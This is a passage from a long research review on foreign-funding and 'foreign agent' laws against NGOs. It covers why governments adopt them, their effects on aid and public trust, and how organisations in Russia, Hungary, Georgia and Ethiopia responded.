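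Protests seem to bring a different response. Chaudhry argues that governments use violence against immediate threats, because legislation takes time, and restrictive laws against longer-term ones. She counted attacks on activists reported by Amnesty International and found that each additional protest in a year was associated with about 4% more attacks the next year. Her evidence that governments facing protests legislate less is weak, because the estimated effect is not statistically significant. Russia passed its 2012 law after only months of protest, so legislation is not always slow.

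Chaudhry's interviews in India help explain the link with elections. She traces India's first foreign-contribution law, passed in 1976, to an NGO campaign that brought down Bihar's state government and then turned to national politics. Her account of the 2010 amendments is less convincing, because it relies partly on elections held in 2014.

### Foreign aid

A government may see foreign aid to NGOs as money for its opponents. If so, more aid should make restrictive laws more likely. Dupuy and colleagues found that multiplying foreign aid by about 2.7 (one log unit) raised the probability of adopting such a law by 6.7%. The combination of aid and competitive elections raised it by 11%.

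These effects are small in absolute terms. With 39 adoptions in 20 years among 153 countries, a country without a law had, on average, about a 1.5% chance of passing one in a given year. If the 6.7% is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, nearly tripling a country's aid would raise that chance to about 1.6%.

The same researchers report that countries with many registered international NGOs were less likely to pass a restrictive law. The risk was 12–15% lower where the number of these NGOs was about three times the average of 667. The researchers suggest that international NGOs can lobby together against a bill. But these NGOs may also prefer to register in countries whose governments already welcome them, which would produce the same figures.

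Chaudhry, by contrast, found that the larger foreign aid was relative to a country's economy, the less likely its government was to restrict foreign funding. Dependence on aid had no clear effect on whether the government barred NGOs from political activity. She argues that poor governments want the clinics and schools that foreign money pays for, so they restrict NGOs' political activity but not their foreign funding. In Nepal, where aid paid for 40% of state spending, the government repressed domestic NGOs involved in the 2006 democracy movement but treated international ones carefully.

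The two findings can be reconciled because how much aid a country receives differs from how much it depends on that aid. A large country can receive enough to finance many critics and still manage without the money, while a small one may be unable to risk losing a much smaller sum. The researchers also studied different groups of countries, and Chaudhry's included rich ones that give aid rather than receive it. Neither finding supports a simple rule that aid provokes restrictive laws.

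The number of NGOs doesn't explain much either. Restrictions multiplied mostly after the rapid growth in NGOs had slowed, and Glasius and colleagues found slightly fewer restrictions in countries where the number of NGOs was growing faster.

Donors' willingness to punish governments may matter more. Christensen and Weinstein argue that fear of retaliation deters some governments from restricting foreign funding. Their figures on military aid are consistent with this. Among less democratic countries that received more US military aid per person than the median, over 60% restricted foreign funding. These governments may have assumed that the US government needed them too much to object.

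### Copying between neighbours

Glasius and colleagues tested two ways in which governments might learn from their neighbours. A government might see mass protests across the border and restrict its own NGOs as a precaution, or it might see another government restrict NGOs with few consequences and do the same.

The researchers found almost no evidence that governments react to protests abroad. The size of demonstrations in neighbouring countries did not predict new restrictions, and large strikes there predicted them only when the researchers defined neighbours by distance instead of by region.

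The evidence that countries copy their neighbours is much stronger. If the average number of types of restriction in the other countries of a region rose by one, a country could be expected to have twice as many types the following year. When the researchers counted every country within 950 kilometres as a neighbour, the figure was 1.5 times. Autocracies had 1.6 to 1.7 times as many restrictions as other countries, so neighbours' laws seem to matter about as much as the type of government.

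Governments also seem to choose the same kinds of restriction as their neighbours. A country in a region where every other country had special registration rules for foreign-funded NGOs adopted such rules about 14 times as fast as one in a region where none had them. For a more realistic difference of 10 percentage points in the share of neighbours with the rules, the same estimate implies adoption about 30% faster. The results for two other restrictions, government approval of foreign grants and limits on political activity by foreign-funded groups, were less consistent and depended on the definition of a neighbour.

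Neighbouring countries often share a legal tradition, a colonial history and the same donors, so they could arrive at similar laws independently. To check this, Glasius and colleagues compared the wording of 26 laws from the Middle East and Africa that were available in English. Twenty of them, passed by 15 states, contained provisions that closely resembled those of other countries, sometimes almost word for word. Similar circumstances alone are unlikely to produce such close matches in wording. Eritrea, Ethiopia and Sudan, for example, all adopted a restriction from Egyptian law.

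Chaudhry also found that governments were more likely to restrict foreign funding or political activity if more of their neighbours had done so. This is not fully independent confirmation, because she and Glasius's team both used Christensen and Weinstein's database. If that database missed laws in some regions, both later studies may have the same gap.

Many governments had already decided to control foreign-funded NGOs before Russia popularised the foreign-agent label. CIVICUS's *Cutting civil society's lifeline* describes Russia's 2012 law as the template for the current wave of foreign-agent laws, and Kyrgyzstan's law supports that view. But Glasius and colleagues found that Bangladesh, Nepal, Bolivia, Belarus and Turkmenistan were among the first to restrict NGOs in other ways, and that Brazil, Russia, India and China came later.

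### Backlash against liberal world culture

Bromley, Schofer and Longhofer think that fear of electoral threats only partly explains the funding laws, which they see as part of a wider cultural backlash. NGOs helped spread liberal ideas such as human rights around the world, often with Western money. As those ideas lose prestige, a government can present restrictions on foreign-funded NGOs as a defence of the nation and expect less criticism.

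The worldwide backlash explanation is hard to separate from copying between neighbours, since both predict that laws will multiply as more governments pass them. The main difference is that a backlash should produce more restrictions everywhere at about the same time, while copying should produce regional clusters.

The data collected by Glasius and colleagues show signs of both. Restrictions rose in almost every region, though hardly at all among the European countries in their sample. The effect of neighbours remained when their main model adjusted for changes that affect all countries in the same year, so the regional clusters are not simply a product of the global trend. The adjustment does not show what caused that trend, and a cultural backlash could be one of the causes.

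There is little direct evidence about public attitudes. Christensen and Weinstein found slightly more restrictions in countries where public opinion was more anti-American, but they had polling data for only 34 countries and called the result "suggestive at best".

The explanations with the best statistical support are therefore that governments fear elections and that they copy their neighbours. The two complement each other, since an insecure government has a reason to restrict its critics, and a neighbour's law gives it wording to copy and some reassurance about the consequences.

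### Whether aid falls after a law passes

Donor governments sent 17% of their bilateral aid through NGOs in 2017, up from 5% in 2005, according to OECD figures in *The Effect of NGO Laws on Bilateral Aid Flows*. A law that makes it harder to fund NGOs could therefore reduce aid even if donors did not want to punish the country that passed it.

The earliest figures suggested a large effect on aid. Christensen and Weinstein compared US economic aid in the five years before and after a change in the law. In countries that restricted foreign funding, average aid fell from nearly $50 million a year to less than $25 million. Grants from the National Endowment for Democracy, an American body that funds civil society groups abroad, changed much less. Christensen and Weinstein attribute this to the Endowment's independence from political pressure and its skill in finding ways to support groups in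 closed countries.

These raw averages cannot show that the laws caused the fall, because governments do not adopt such laws at random. A government that restricts NGOs may also be jailing journalists or quarrelling with the United States, which might have cut its aid for those reasons.

Dupuy and Prakash (2018), in *Do Donors Reduce Bilateral Aid to Countries With Restrictive NGO Laws?*, used data for developing countries from 1993 to 2012 and also found that bilateral aid, which one government gives directly to another country, fell after a country adopted a restrictive law. Following the same countries over time is better than comparing raw averages, but a fall in total aid does not show which recipients lost money.

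In *Are Donors Really Responding?*, Chaudhry and Heiss therefore examined how donors distributed their aid and which issues they funded, using data on 148 countries from 1981 to 2013. A donor can move money from election monitoring to vaccination without changing the total it spends in a country, so total aid alone would not reveal that election monitors had lost their funding.

Aid records for 2005 to 2019, covering 19 donor governments and 110 recipient countries, show such a difference. After a country adopted a restrictive NGO law, total aid did not fall measurably. But the donors that had given the largest shares of their aid to democracy work cut their democracy aid by about 70%, or roughly $3.3 million a year for the average donor-recipient pair. Other donors made no lasting change. The 70% average counts a small donor's cut as much as a large one's, so total democracy funding may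 have fallen by more or less than that.

Democracy aid that went through NGOs declined, but democracy aid that went through the recipient government did not. Most estimates show no fall in aid for services and infrastructure, though one estimate is a 23% drop among the donors most committed to democracy. A government that passes such a law can thus reduce its critics' funding and keep most of the aid it wants. If other governments notice this, fear of retaliation will restrain them less than Christensen and Weinstein expected.

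The fall in democracy aid remains about as large after adjusting for other signs of democratic decline, including less competitive elections and the imprisonment and murder of journalists. This makes it more likely that the laws themselves reduced aid, but does not prove it, because donors also react to things that no dataset records, such as private warnings from a minister.

All these figures cover government aid. A private foundation has no embassy to protect and may have no other business in the country, so it could respond differently.

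### Strict texts and mild texts

Researchers who code laws record what a government may do, which can differ greatly from what it does, as Ethiopia and Cambodia show. Ethiopia's 2009 law was among the strictest in the world, with a 10% cap on foreign funding for rights work. Yet only two of the five donors most committed to democracy work there reduced their democracy aid, because the government let donors negotiate exemptions for their own programmes and for international NGOs. Donors kept their totals up partly by moving money away from local groups.

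Cambodia's 2015 law did not explicitly limit foreign funding, but all five of the equivalent donors cut their democracy aid by at least half. Sweden, previously the largest donor, kept supporting twelve local human rights organisations through the Swedish NGO Diakonia. Reviewers found that Diakonia kept a low profile to protect its staff and its registration, and encouraged its partners to do the same. A dataset that scored these two laws by their wording would have ranked their effects on aid in the wrong order.

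Coding also misses changes in severity. If a government first requires approval for large foreign grants and later for all of them, Glasius and colleagues count one restriction in both cases. Russia's repeated amendments would be hard to see in such data.

### Rich democracies

Most of this research concerns countries that receive aid. Dupuy and colleagues excluded rich countries. Glasius and colleagues relied mainly on reports by advocacy groups, which tend to write about countries with restrictions, so democracies that never adopted any are missing from their sample. Among the democracies they included, the average number of restrictions rose from 0.47 in 1992 to 1.47 in 2016, but that rise is weak evidence about democracies in general.

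In Chaudhry's broader sample, restrictions on foreign funding and support were in force in about 2% of the yearly observations for democracies and 14% of those for autocracies. Bans on political activity by NGOs were more common in both groups, at 18% and 29%. Belgium, France, Spain, Norway and Japan had none of the restrictions she recorded.

Rich democracies such as the United States fit these categories poorly. Glasius and colleagues list the United States among the countries that place special restrictions on registering foreign-funded NGOs. If they meant FARA, the description is wrong, because FARA's control test does not depend on funding. Two of the main predictors also have little meaning there, because the United States does not depend on foreign aid and almost any contested legislative election would put it at the top of Chaudhry's scale. Her model therefore cannot predict when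 an American government would restrict foreign-funded groups or start using an old law against them.

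## Surveys and experiments: what a foreign label does to trust and giving

A foreign label may make people believe a group less, or stop giving it money or working with it even if they still believe what it publishes. Alternatively, supporters who see the label as an attack may rally to the group. Commentators often cite evidence for one of these effects as proof of another. The European courts concluded that foreign labels stigmatise, but they relied on the wording of the laws and on what had happened to particular groups. Polls and experiments can test the effects more directly, although few have tested the label itself.

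### What Russians understand by "foreign agent"

The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, interviewed 1,600 adults in their homes in December 2016. Its *Foreign Agent* reports that 57% said the term had mainly negative associations, close to the 60% that the applicants in *Ecodefence* cited for that month. Asked what the term brought to mind, 45% mentioned spies, recruiters or infiltrators. Only 5% mentioned foreign money or sponsors, although foreign money was what brought a group under the 2012 law.

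The law was four years old by then, but 73% of respondents had never heard of it, so most of the stigma probably came from the phrase itself rather than the law. A milder label, such as Hungary's "organisation in receipt of support from abroad", has no such history, so the Russian figures are a poor guide to its effects.

Many Russians also disliked foreign funding in itself. While 60% found it acceptable for a Russian non-profit to take grants from Russian charities, only 27% said the same of American charities. Two-thirds thought an organisation with foreign money would serve its sponsors' interests, and 17% thought it could stay independent. A labelled group might therefore lose trust because of the words "foreign agent" or because people learn where its money comes from, and a poll cannot separate the two effects.

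The state pollster VCIOM reports harsher views. In September 2023, 61% of its respondents agreed that foreign agents were "traitors who spread lies about our country for money from unfriendly countries", according to TASS's *Majority of Russians think foreign agents are traitors to Motherland*. The opposing answer described them as fighters for citizens' rights and free speech, which left little room for a moderate opinion. TASS's *More than 40% of Russians view foreign agents as enemies, traitors* reports that in October 2025, 41% said a foreign agent was above all an enemy and a traitor. The wording had changed, so the lower figure is not evidence that hostility fell.

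The 2023 poll did not measure what people would have thought of the same groups without the label, so it cannot show that the Russian authorities were successfully using the label to manipulate opinion. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia successfully manipulates public opinion by labelling foreign agents* (2023) reports that British military intelligence took the poll as a sign that they were.

### Whether the label changes people's view of a group

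The Levada Center has also asked Russians how their attitude to an NGO, politician or media outlet would change if they learned it was on the register. The table combines two of its reports, *Mass perception of “foreign agents”*, which covers the December 2022 poll, and *Mass perception of “foreign agents”: November 2023*.

| Poll | Had heard of the law | Attitude would worsen | Would not change | Would improve |
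|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 42% | 26% | 58% | 4% |
| December 2022 | 53% | About a third | Half | About 4% |
| November 2023 | 63% | 36% | Almost half | 4% |

"Would not change" is an ambiguous answer. Some news coverage in 2021 added the 58% to the 4% and reported that 62% of Russians stayed loyal to labelled NGOs, but people who already disliked a group, or had never heard of it, would also have answered "would not change". Respondents were also predicting their reaction to a situation many of them had not faced. In autumn 2021, 65% did not know that the state kept a register of "foreign agent" media, according to Meduza's *Polling shows that Russians just don’t care about ‘foreign agent’ designations* (2021).

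The war may have changed how Russians answer pollsters, so the rise from 26% to 36% may not reflect growing stigma. Re: Russia's *Foreign Agents and Wartime Anomalies* (2023) points out that many unrelated answers also shifted in 2022. The share who feared that a relative would fall ill dropped from a stable 80% to 64%, and fewer people feared a world war than in 2021. If Russians had simply rallied behind their government against an external threat, fear of war should have risen. The 2021 figures are therefore more reliable than the later ones, though people had reasons to be careful about what they told pollsters then too.

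Fear probably makes respondents sound more hostile to foreign agents than they are. Levada's own status could have the opposite effect. The ministry designated it a foreign agent in September 2016, and people who object to foreign agents might refuse to take part in its surveys. Its director, Lev Gudkov, said a month later that no more than 1% of respondents had refused to talk to its interviewers for this reason, according to *Russians May Care Far Less about Foreign Agent Designations than Kremlin Thinks* (Goble, 2016).

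Gudkov's figure is one of the few that record what people did rather than what they expected to do. It comes from an interested party and covers only a few weeks, but later events are consistent with it. *The Kremlin blamed our work* (Gerber and Zavisca, 2016) predicted that the label would probably put the Levada Center out of business, but the center was still publishing polls in 2026. However, answering a pollster's questions takes less commitment than donating to a labelled group or appearing on its platform.

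### Experiments on foreign funding

Experiments can isolate the effect of foreign money by telling only some respondents about it. Freedom House's *How is Civil Society Perceived Locally?* (2024) used a conjoint experiment in eight countries, with between 750 and 1,000 respondents in each. Respondents saw two invented NGOs whose funders, missions, ages and recent activities varied at random, and picked the more trustworthy one.

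For the six countries where the results allow the comparison, the table shows how much less likely respondents were to choose an NGO funded by a government than one funded by "community sources".

| Country | Funded by own government | Funded by foreign governments |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 17% | 28% |
| Brazil | 16% | 26% |
| Indonesia | About 2% | 22% |
| Poland | 6% | 18% |
| Colombia | 8–9% | 8–9% |
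| Philippines | About 0% | 5–10% |

In Turkey and Venezuela, foreign government money also reduced trust. But in South Africa and Brazil, money from the respondents' own government reduced trust more than half as much as foreign government money did, and in Colombia it reduced trust at least as much. So part of the apparent suspicion of foreigners is suspicion of governments.

Advocacy also lowered trust. Colombians were 10% more likely to choose an NGO that gave direct aid than one that met officials to inform policy, a difference about as large as the effect of foreign funding there. A policy group may therefore start with less public trust than a food bank, regardless of who funds it.

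These figures probably overstate how much funding matters in ordinary life, where people seldom judge an NGO from four facts that include its funder. Freedom House recruited respondents through mobile apps, so they were younger and more urban than their countries' populations. The experiment also did not test private foreign donors, such as foundations, or any official label.

An Israeli experiment did include private donors and found much less suspicion. *Foreign Agents?* (Efrat and Yair, 2024) surveyed 2,613 Israelis online in January 2023. Each respondent read a short text that named three real NGOs, either liberal or conservative, and listed who funded many of the country's NGOs. The listed funders were Israeli citizens, foreign private donors or, for the liberal NGOs only, the US government or several European governments.

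Negative views of NGOs, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.48 among people who read about Israeli funding and 0.54 among those who read about foreign funding. Even this small difference may exaggerate the loss of trust, because one of the four statements behind the score was that NGOs promote foreign interests. People may agree with that more readily after reading about foreign money, without otherwise thinking less of the groups. Support for restricting NGOs was 0.61 in both cases. For liberal NGOs, it made almost no difference whether the foreign money came from governments or private donors.

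Political disagreement with an NGO mattered about three times as much as its funding. Right-wing respondents rated liberal NGOs 0.65 on the negative scale and conservative ones 0.47, while left-wing respondents gave conservative NGOs 0.50 and liberal ones 0.35. Both sides also wanted tighter restrictions on the groups they disagreed with. An accusation of foreign influence may therefore persuade mainly people who already oppose the group.

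Efrat and Yair argue that if Israelis, who tend to resent foreign criticism, do not want harsher rules for foreign-funded NGOs, people elsewhere may not either. But Israeli politicians had been attacking foreign-funded NGOs for years. Many respondents may already have assumed that these groups took foreign money, in which case they learned little from the text. The effect could be larger in a country where the accusation is new.

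### Labels on state media

Social media platforms have attached labels to outlets that governments fund or control, and researchers have tested whether the labels make readers believe those outlets less. YouTube's label named the government that funded a channel but included no judgment of its videos' accuracy, so any effect had to come from what viewers already thought of that government and of state-funded news.

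Earlier research, which focused on Russian outlets, suggested that labeling state media can reduce belief in false claims. In *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, Betzer, Booth and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in the United States. They showed people false claims from a state outlet with and without the "state-affiliated media" tag that Twitter used in 2022. The tag had no measurable effect on belief, apparently because few people noticed it. Fact-check labels, which addressed the claim itself, worked much better.

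These results apply only partly to independent NGOs. A small notice that readers overlook will probably do an NGO little harm, but Russian groups have to put their label on everything they publish, so it is harder to miss. A state-media tag also indicates, usually correctly, that a government funds or controls the outlet, whereas a "foreign agent" label suggests foreign control of a group that may have no government funding and, in Russia, may have no foreign funding either. A null result for the tag therefore does not show that the label is harmless, and evidence that people discount Russian state television would not show that they discount a charity with a Swedish grant.

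The closest experimental evidence from Russia is about trust in media outlets, not the effect of the label. *Rethinking Propaganda* (Shirikov, 2022) reports two randomised experiments in which government supporters trusted reports from state media more than reports from independent media. In Levada's polls, supporters of the president, television viewers and older people are the most likely to say they would think worse of a labelled group. Many of them may have had little trust in such groups before the label was applied.

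### Giving and working together

The cross-country figures on aid after restrictive laws cover aid from governments. In *Dynamics of International Giving*, Chaudhry and Heiss (2020) noted that little was known about how a crackdown affects private donors. For a later experiment, reported in *Navigating Hostility*, Chaudhry, Dotson and Heiss (2025) asked a nationally representative sample of likely donors in the United States to choose between international nonprofits whose features varied at random. An earlier manuscript, *Why Donors Donate*, lists some of these features: the organisation (Amnesty International, Greenpeace, Oxfam or the Red Cross), the issue it worked on, and whether its money came from small donors, a few wealthy ones or government grants.

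Respondents were less inclined to give to an organisation if they learned that the government of a country where it worked had criticised it or restricted it by law. Financial transparency and accountability protected organisations against this loss of support, so an NGO in this position can defend itself to some extent by publishing its accounts voluntarily.

This is the best available evidence that official hostility can reduce private giving, but the hostility came from a foreign government. American donors might take more notice of a label from their own government, or might fear legal trouble if they gave. The experiment also measured stated choices rather than real gifts, and it tested criticism and restrictions in general rather than a foreign-agent label. Even if giving falls on average, some donors may give more to a group because a government is attacking it.

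Evidence on partnerships consists mostly of individual cases, such as the schools and border guards in *Ecodefence* that stopped working with labelled groups. These cases do not prove a loss of trust, because a head teacher who thinks highly of a speaker may still cancel a talk out of fear of the ministry. Opinion research would not detect that fear, but the group would still lose its audience.

### Whether supporters rally

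There is little evidence that a label gains a group new sympathy. In Levada's polls from 2021 to 2023, a steady 4% of Russians said they would think better of a labelled group. Fear may keep that number down. Even 4% of a large population could support a small organisation if they gave money, but the polls did not ask whether they would.

Opinion turned against the law for a time in 2021, when the ministry first applied the label widely to independent Russian media, including Meduza and the television channel Dozhd. The Levada Center found that, among people who had heard of the law, the share who saw it as a way to pressure independent organisations rose from 26% in 2016 to 48% in October 2021. But the share who would think better of a labelled group did not rise.

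Two studies of state media suggest that labels may make an existing audience more loyal. In a preprint of the Twitter experiment, Nyhan and his co-authors (2023) report that the tags may have increased belief in false claims among people who most trusted state-affiliated media. They did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is only a lead for further research. *Look who's watching* (2021), an observational study of YouTube, found that videos from the Russian broadcaster RT received fewer likes but also fewer critical comments after the labels appeared. The study suggests that casual viewers withdrew while committed ones defended their beliefs. YouTube did not assign the labels at random, so other changes at the time could also explain the pattern.

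### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have shown Russians the same article or NGO with and without the "foreign agent" label. Research on how the government stigmatised NGOs after 2012, such as Zavyalova's *Stigmatization by an Authoritarian Government* (2025), does not measure the effect on the public.

A useful experiment would show everyone the same report from the same NGO and vary only the notice attached to it. One version would have no notice, one would state plainly that a named foreign foundation paid for the work, one would carry a mild legal label like Hungary's, and one would use the words "foreign agent". Comparing responses to the plain statement and to "foreign agent" would separate the effect of the information from the effect of the term, which no poll has done.

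The researchers would need to measure belief in the report separately from willingness to support the group, preferably by giving participants a small sum to keep or donate. They would also need enough existing supporters in the sample to detect whether the label makes them rally behind the group. Academics have run online experiments with thousands of Russians during the war, so testing belief there is feasible. Real donations to labelled groups could put Russian participants at risk, so the donation test would be safer in a country without such a law. A companion study of officials, journalists and foundation staff would matter at least as much, because an advocacy group depends on them more than on the general public.

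## Field studies: what organisations did when the laws were enforced

A group that comes under a foreign-funding law has to decide whether to comply, refuse, restructure, change what it works on, move abroad or close. Researchers have interviewed people who faced that decision in Russia and Ethiopia. Court cases and official registers show what happened to groups they did not interview. Interviews mostly reach organisations that survived, so they are better evidence of how groups coped than of how many survived.

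### How many Russian groups closed

By 2016 at least 30 Russian groups had shut down rather than accept the foreign-agent label, according to CIVICUS. The fullest count, by Human Rights Watch (2017), covers environmental groups. Human Rights Watch tried to contact all 29 that the ministry had designated, and interviewed current or former directors of 18. Fourteen of these groups had closed or suspended all work, three were carrying on under the label, and one had given up foreign funding and got off the register.

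Of the 18 groups that gave interviews, 14 (78%) had closed, but the closure rate for all 29 depends on the other 11. It would be 48% if all 11 were still working and 86% if all had closed. The true rate is probably towards the upper end of that range, because Human Rights Watch could find no contact details for five of the 11, and this is more likely to happen when a group has disbanded.

Some members of Baikal Environmental Wave, which had campaigned against pollution of Lake Baikal, continued their work in another organisation after the group closed in 2016. Conversely, a group can stay registered after losing most of its activities, so neither the register nor a count of closures measures how much advocacy remains.

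### Complying

*Civil Society under the Law ‘On Foreign Agents’* (Tysiachniouk, Tulaeva and Henry, 2018) classifies how Russian environmental groups tried to survive designation. Some followed the law as closely as they could. Others complied on paper while working around it, gave up their legal registration, or left the country. A Russian-language article by the same researchers, *Strategies of Environmental NGOs in the Context of the Law on Foreign Agents* (Tulaeva, Tysiachniouk and Henry, 2017), gives more detail, based on 19 interviews.

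The researchers found no environmental group that had registered voluntarily, so full compliance usually meant giving up foreign money. Sakhalin Environment Watch, for example, returned a grant from Leonardo DiCaprio's foundation to get off the register. Groups could do this if they could quickly end their foreign projects or replace the money. Returning the grant gained the Sakhalin group only a few years, because it was among those forced to shut in 2022, according to *Divergence of environmental activism in wartime Russia* (Althier, Tysiachniouk and Kotilainen, 2026).

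Dront, an environmental centre in Nizhny Novgorod, stopped taking the foreign funding that inspectors had identified in spring 2015, but in July they found more, including a loan it had already repaid and a newsletter subscription from another group designated as a foreign agent. Tulaeva and colleagues report that the authorities also counted a river-cleaning grant from a Russian Orthodox Church fund, because some of the fund's money had come through Cyprus. The centre closed after finishing its projects for the year.

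Groups that kept their foreign-agent status had to do much more paperwork. A former co-chair of Baikal Environmental Wave told Human Rights Watch that working under the label would have required an extra employee just to prepare documents for the ministry. Bellona Murmansk, which monitored nuclear and industrial pollution, put the foreign-agent label on its own articles on a website it ran with another group. The ministry still fined it 300,000 roubles (about $5,000) over two unlabelled articles that Bellona said were the other group's responsibility. Bellona could not pay the fine and closed in October 2015.

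Court appeals did little to reduce these costs. None of the environmental groups that Tulaeva and colleagues studied had overturned its designation in court, though the Siberian Ecological Center got a fine reduced from 300,000 to 50,000 roubles. Bellona Murmansk did not appeal against its designation because it expected to lose and could not spare the money or staff.

### The dissolution of Memorial

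Memorial, founded in the last years of the Soviet Union to document political repression, had far more support and legal expertise than these groups. Its two main organisations were International Memorial, which kept archives and researched Soviet history, and the Memorial Human Rights Centre, which monitored current abuses. The ministry designated the centre in 2014 and International Memorial in 2016.

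Courts later fined both organisations repeatedly for publishing material, including social media posts, without the foreign-agent label. In November 2021 the Prosecutor General's Office asked the Supreme Court to dissolve International Memorial, arguing that the missing labels were repeated, gross violations of the law. Memorial replied that it had already been punished for these omissions and had corrected them, and that dissolving it would be out of proportion to the offence.

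In his closing speech, the prosecutor moved on from labels and accused Memorial of portraying the Soviet Union as a terrorist state and whitewashing Nazi collaborators. He suggested that someone was paying it to do so. The Supreme Court ordered International Memorial's dissolution on 28 December 2021. The next day a Moscow court dissolved the Human Rights Centre, which prosecutors had also accused of justifying extremism and terrorism. International Memorial lost its appeal two months later.

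The speech suggests that the authorities objected mainly to Memorial's account of Soviet history. To dissolve Memorial over its research, they would have had to argue about the historical record, but they could prove a breach of the labelling duty with just a screenshot. An organisation that publishes a great deal will probably miss a label occasionally even if it tries to comply, and every omission strengthens the case for closing it.

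Small groups and individuals faced the same risk. According to the 2024 *Kobaliya* judgment, the authorities fined a man 50,000 roubles for sharing two reports from an environmental conference without the label.

The pressure on Memorial's members continued after its dissolution. Oleg Orlov, a former co-chair of its human rights organisation, went on trial over his criticism of the war. In his closing statement in February 2024, he said that the authorities now banned "any independent thought", according to Human Rights Watch. The court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

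### Refusing to register

Several prominent Hungarian groups, including the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee and Amnesty International's Hungarian branch, announced in 2017 that they would not register under the new Act. Before parliament repealed the Act, no court imposed its heaviest penalty, dissolution, on any group for refusing to register.

These groups were well placed to refuse to register because they had lawyers, international support and donors who did not mind that they were unregistered. The Act's warning stages gave them time, and the European Commission's lawsuit made a crackdown more awkward for the government. A small provincial charity that depended on a state grant had much less reason to take the risk.

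The Power of Humanity Foundation, which works with young people in the city of Pécs, was harmed without facing the heaviest sanctions. In 2017 the city council urged residents not to rent premises to the foundation because it had a grant from George Soros's Open Society Foundations. In 2020, after the Court of Justice had ruled against the Act, the Hungarian agency that distributes EU education grants rejected the foundation's application because it had not registered as foreign-funded. The foundation lost access to this public money without any prosecutor having to act. The council's appeal did not depend on the Act, so part of the harm came from the government's wider campaign against Soros.

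Most leading Georgian watchdogs also refused to register under the 2024 law. Georgia had thousands of legally registered NGOs, and the justice ministry reported 476 applications by the first deadline that September. A boycott on this scale makes enforcement harder, because officials have to find and fine each group separately.

The Georgian authorities then used criminal law against groups that had avoided the foreign-agent label by refusing to register. In August 2025 prosecutors had the bank accounts of seven leading groups frozen in an investigation into alleged sabotage, claiming that the groups had bought protective equipment for violent protesters. Prosecutors can do this whether or not a group has registered, and they do not have to prove that it is a foreign agent. A group with a frozen account cannot pay its staff or rent.

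Ethiopian rights groups rarely defied the 2009 cap on foreign funding. The Ethiopian Human Rights Council did and kept its mandate, but the authorities froze its accounts and it had to close nine of its 12 offices. An Ethiopian rights group that defied the cap could lose its money at once, whereas a Hungarian group that ignored the Act could keep spending its grants while it waited for a prosecutor's letter.

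### Restructuring

Some Russian groups dissolved the designated organisation and founded a new one with much the same name and members. Others set up a company to receive foreign money, because the law did not yet apply to companies. Tulaeva and colleagues found that stronger groups with international partners were more likely to reorganise this way. These groups needed donors willing to pay the company and enough staff to run two organisations. Smaller groups tended to dissolve first to avoid fines, or to continue without registration.

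SPOK, a group that protected old-growth forests in north-west Russia, replaced itself with a new NGO for conservation and a company for paid forestry work. Its members thought the split made the group more resilient. But its former chair told Human Rights Watch that the new NGO had to dismiss its paid staff and rely on volunteers, because donations from Russians could not fund the same work. The group had monitored logging in several regions but now worked only in Karelia.

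Other foreign support no longer appeared in the accounts. A foreign sponsor could pay directly for a conference room and the guests' hotels, so that the Russian group never received any money to declare. Some groups also made informal deals with regional justice officials, in which the groups promised not to appeal against designation and the officials did not collect the fine. The law gave groups a reason to make their funding less visible and gave officials an opportunity to bargain in private, although the government defended it as a transparency measure.

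Working without registration suited long-established groups that people already knew and trusted. The Committee to Save the Pechora River, which monitored oil companies in northern Russia, worked this way and relied on registered partners. An unregistered group avoided audits and reports, but it could not apply for state grants or take part in official environmental reviews.

Parliament later closed many of these gaps by extending the law to informal associations and individuals. Althier and colleagues interviewed 34 representatives of environmental groups between 2022 and 2025. They mention an unregistered group in Arkhangelsk that the ministry designated in 2022. Kedr-Media, an environmental news outlet, officially closed in January 2024 after its designation and reappeared as Smola-Media, which avoided sensitive politics. The ministry designated Smola-Media too, and the outlet went back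 to its old name.

### Changing the subject

Under the Ethiopian law, the obvious way for a group to keep its foreign money was to change what it worked on. In *Who Survived?*, Dupuy, Ron and Prakash (2015) combined official records with interviews, most of them held in Addis Ababa in August 2011. They found that most local human rights groups had disappeared. Only seven of the rights-focused groups whose status they checked still worked specifically on human rights.

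The number of registered local NGOs fell by about 25%, from 2,275 in 2009 to 1,701 in 2011, while the number of international NGOs fell only from 266 to 262. INCLUDE, a research platform on African development, gives a larger fall of 45% for federally registered and international NGOs in its summary of the study, probably because the summary covers more kinds of organisation. Both figures include "briefcase NGOs" that existed mainly on paper, so the public lost nothing from some of the closures.

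Many surviving organisations kept their programmes but described rights work as "development" or "service provision". Others changed the work itself and moved to services for the poor, research, or training for other NGOs. This was more expensive, and it left fewer rights groups for people who needed one. Organisations with several programmes could drop one, but groups that worked only on human rights had no other programmes to continue, and many closed.

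A few organisations received permission to continue rights work with foreign money. *Who Survived?* names two, a pro-government prison charity and a women's coalition on HIV/AIDS chaired by the former first lady. Good relations with the government therefore spared some groups from having to change their work.

These findings depend less on accounts from surviving organisations than those of most field studies, because the official register also shows which groups had disappeared. But the register cannot show whether a group that renamed its programmes was still doing rights work. In a separate survey, a task force of Ethiopian civil society organisations asked groups about their actual work, but only 32 of the 70 it approached replied.

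Some of the damage was reversible. ICNL's *Seven Years On*, which assesses the more liberal law of 2019, found that renewed access to foreign funding had helped organisations resume work they had given up. Its case studies cover groups that are operating now, so they provide little evidence about those that closed for good after 2009.

### Whether a technical subject protects a group

Russian environmental groups were in a safer position than Ethiopian rights groups, because the 2012 law exempted the protection of plants and animals. Many also did technical work that favoured no political party. The authorities still designated them as foreign agents because of their methods. Human Rights Watch found that the activities listed as political included assessing hunting quotas for elk and bears, and organising trips for Russian officials to nuclear waste sites abroad. Inspectors even cited one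 group, Dront, for declining to comment on a local bill that it considered irrelevant to the environment.

Who a group had opposed mattered more than which issue it worked on. Tulaeva and colleagues report that a radioactive waste company requested an inspection of Green World, which opposed a planned waste site near St Petersburg, and that a timber company requested an inspection of SPOK, with which it was in dispute. Neither inspection led directly to designation, but later ones did. The Gebler Ecological Society in the Altai region had won a court case in 2010 against logging in a nature reserve, and its former chairman believed that officials designated it because it fought local corruption.

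After prosecutors first ordered Baikal Environmental Wave to register as a foreign agent in 2013, the group removed legal advocacy and law reform from its charter. The ministry still designated it two years later, citing its petition to close a polluting paper mill and its members' criticism of the official response to wildfires. Groups that switched to collecting litter or cleaning rivers were safer, but only because they had stopped challenging anyone powerful.

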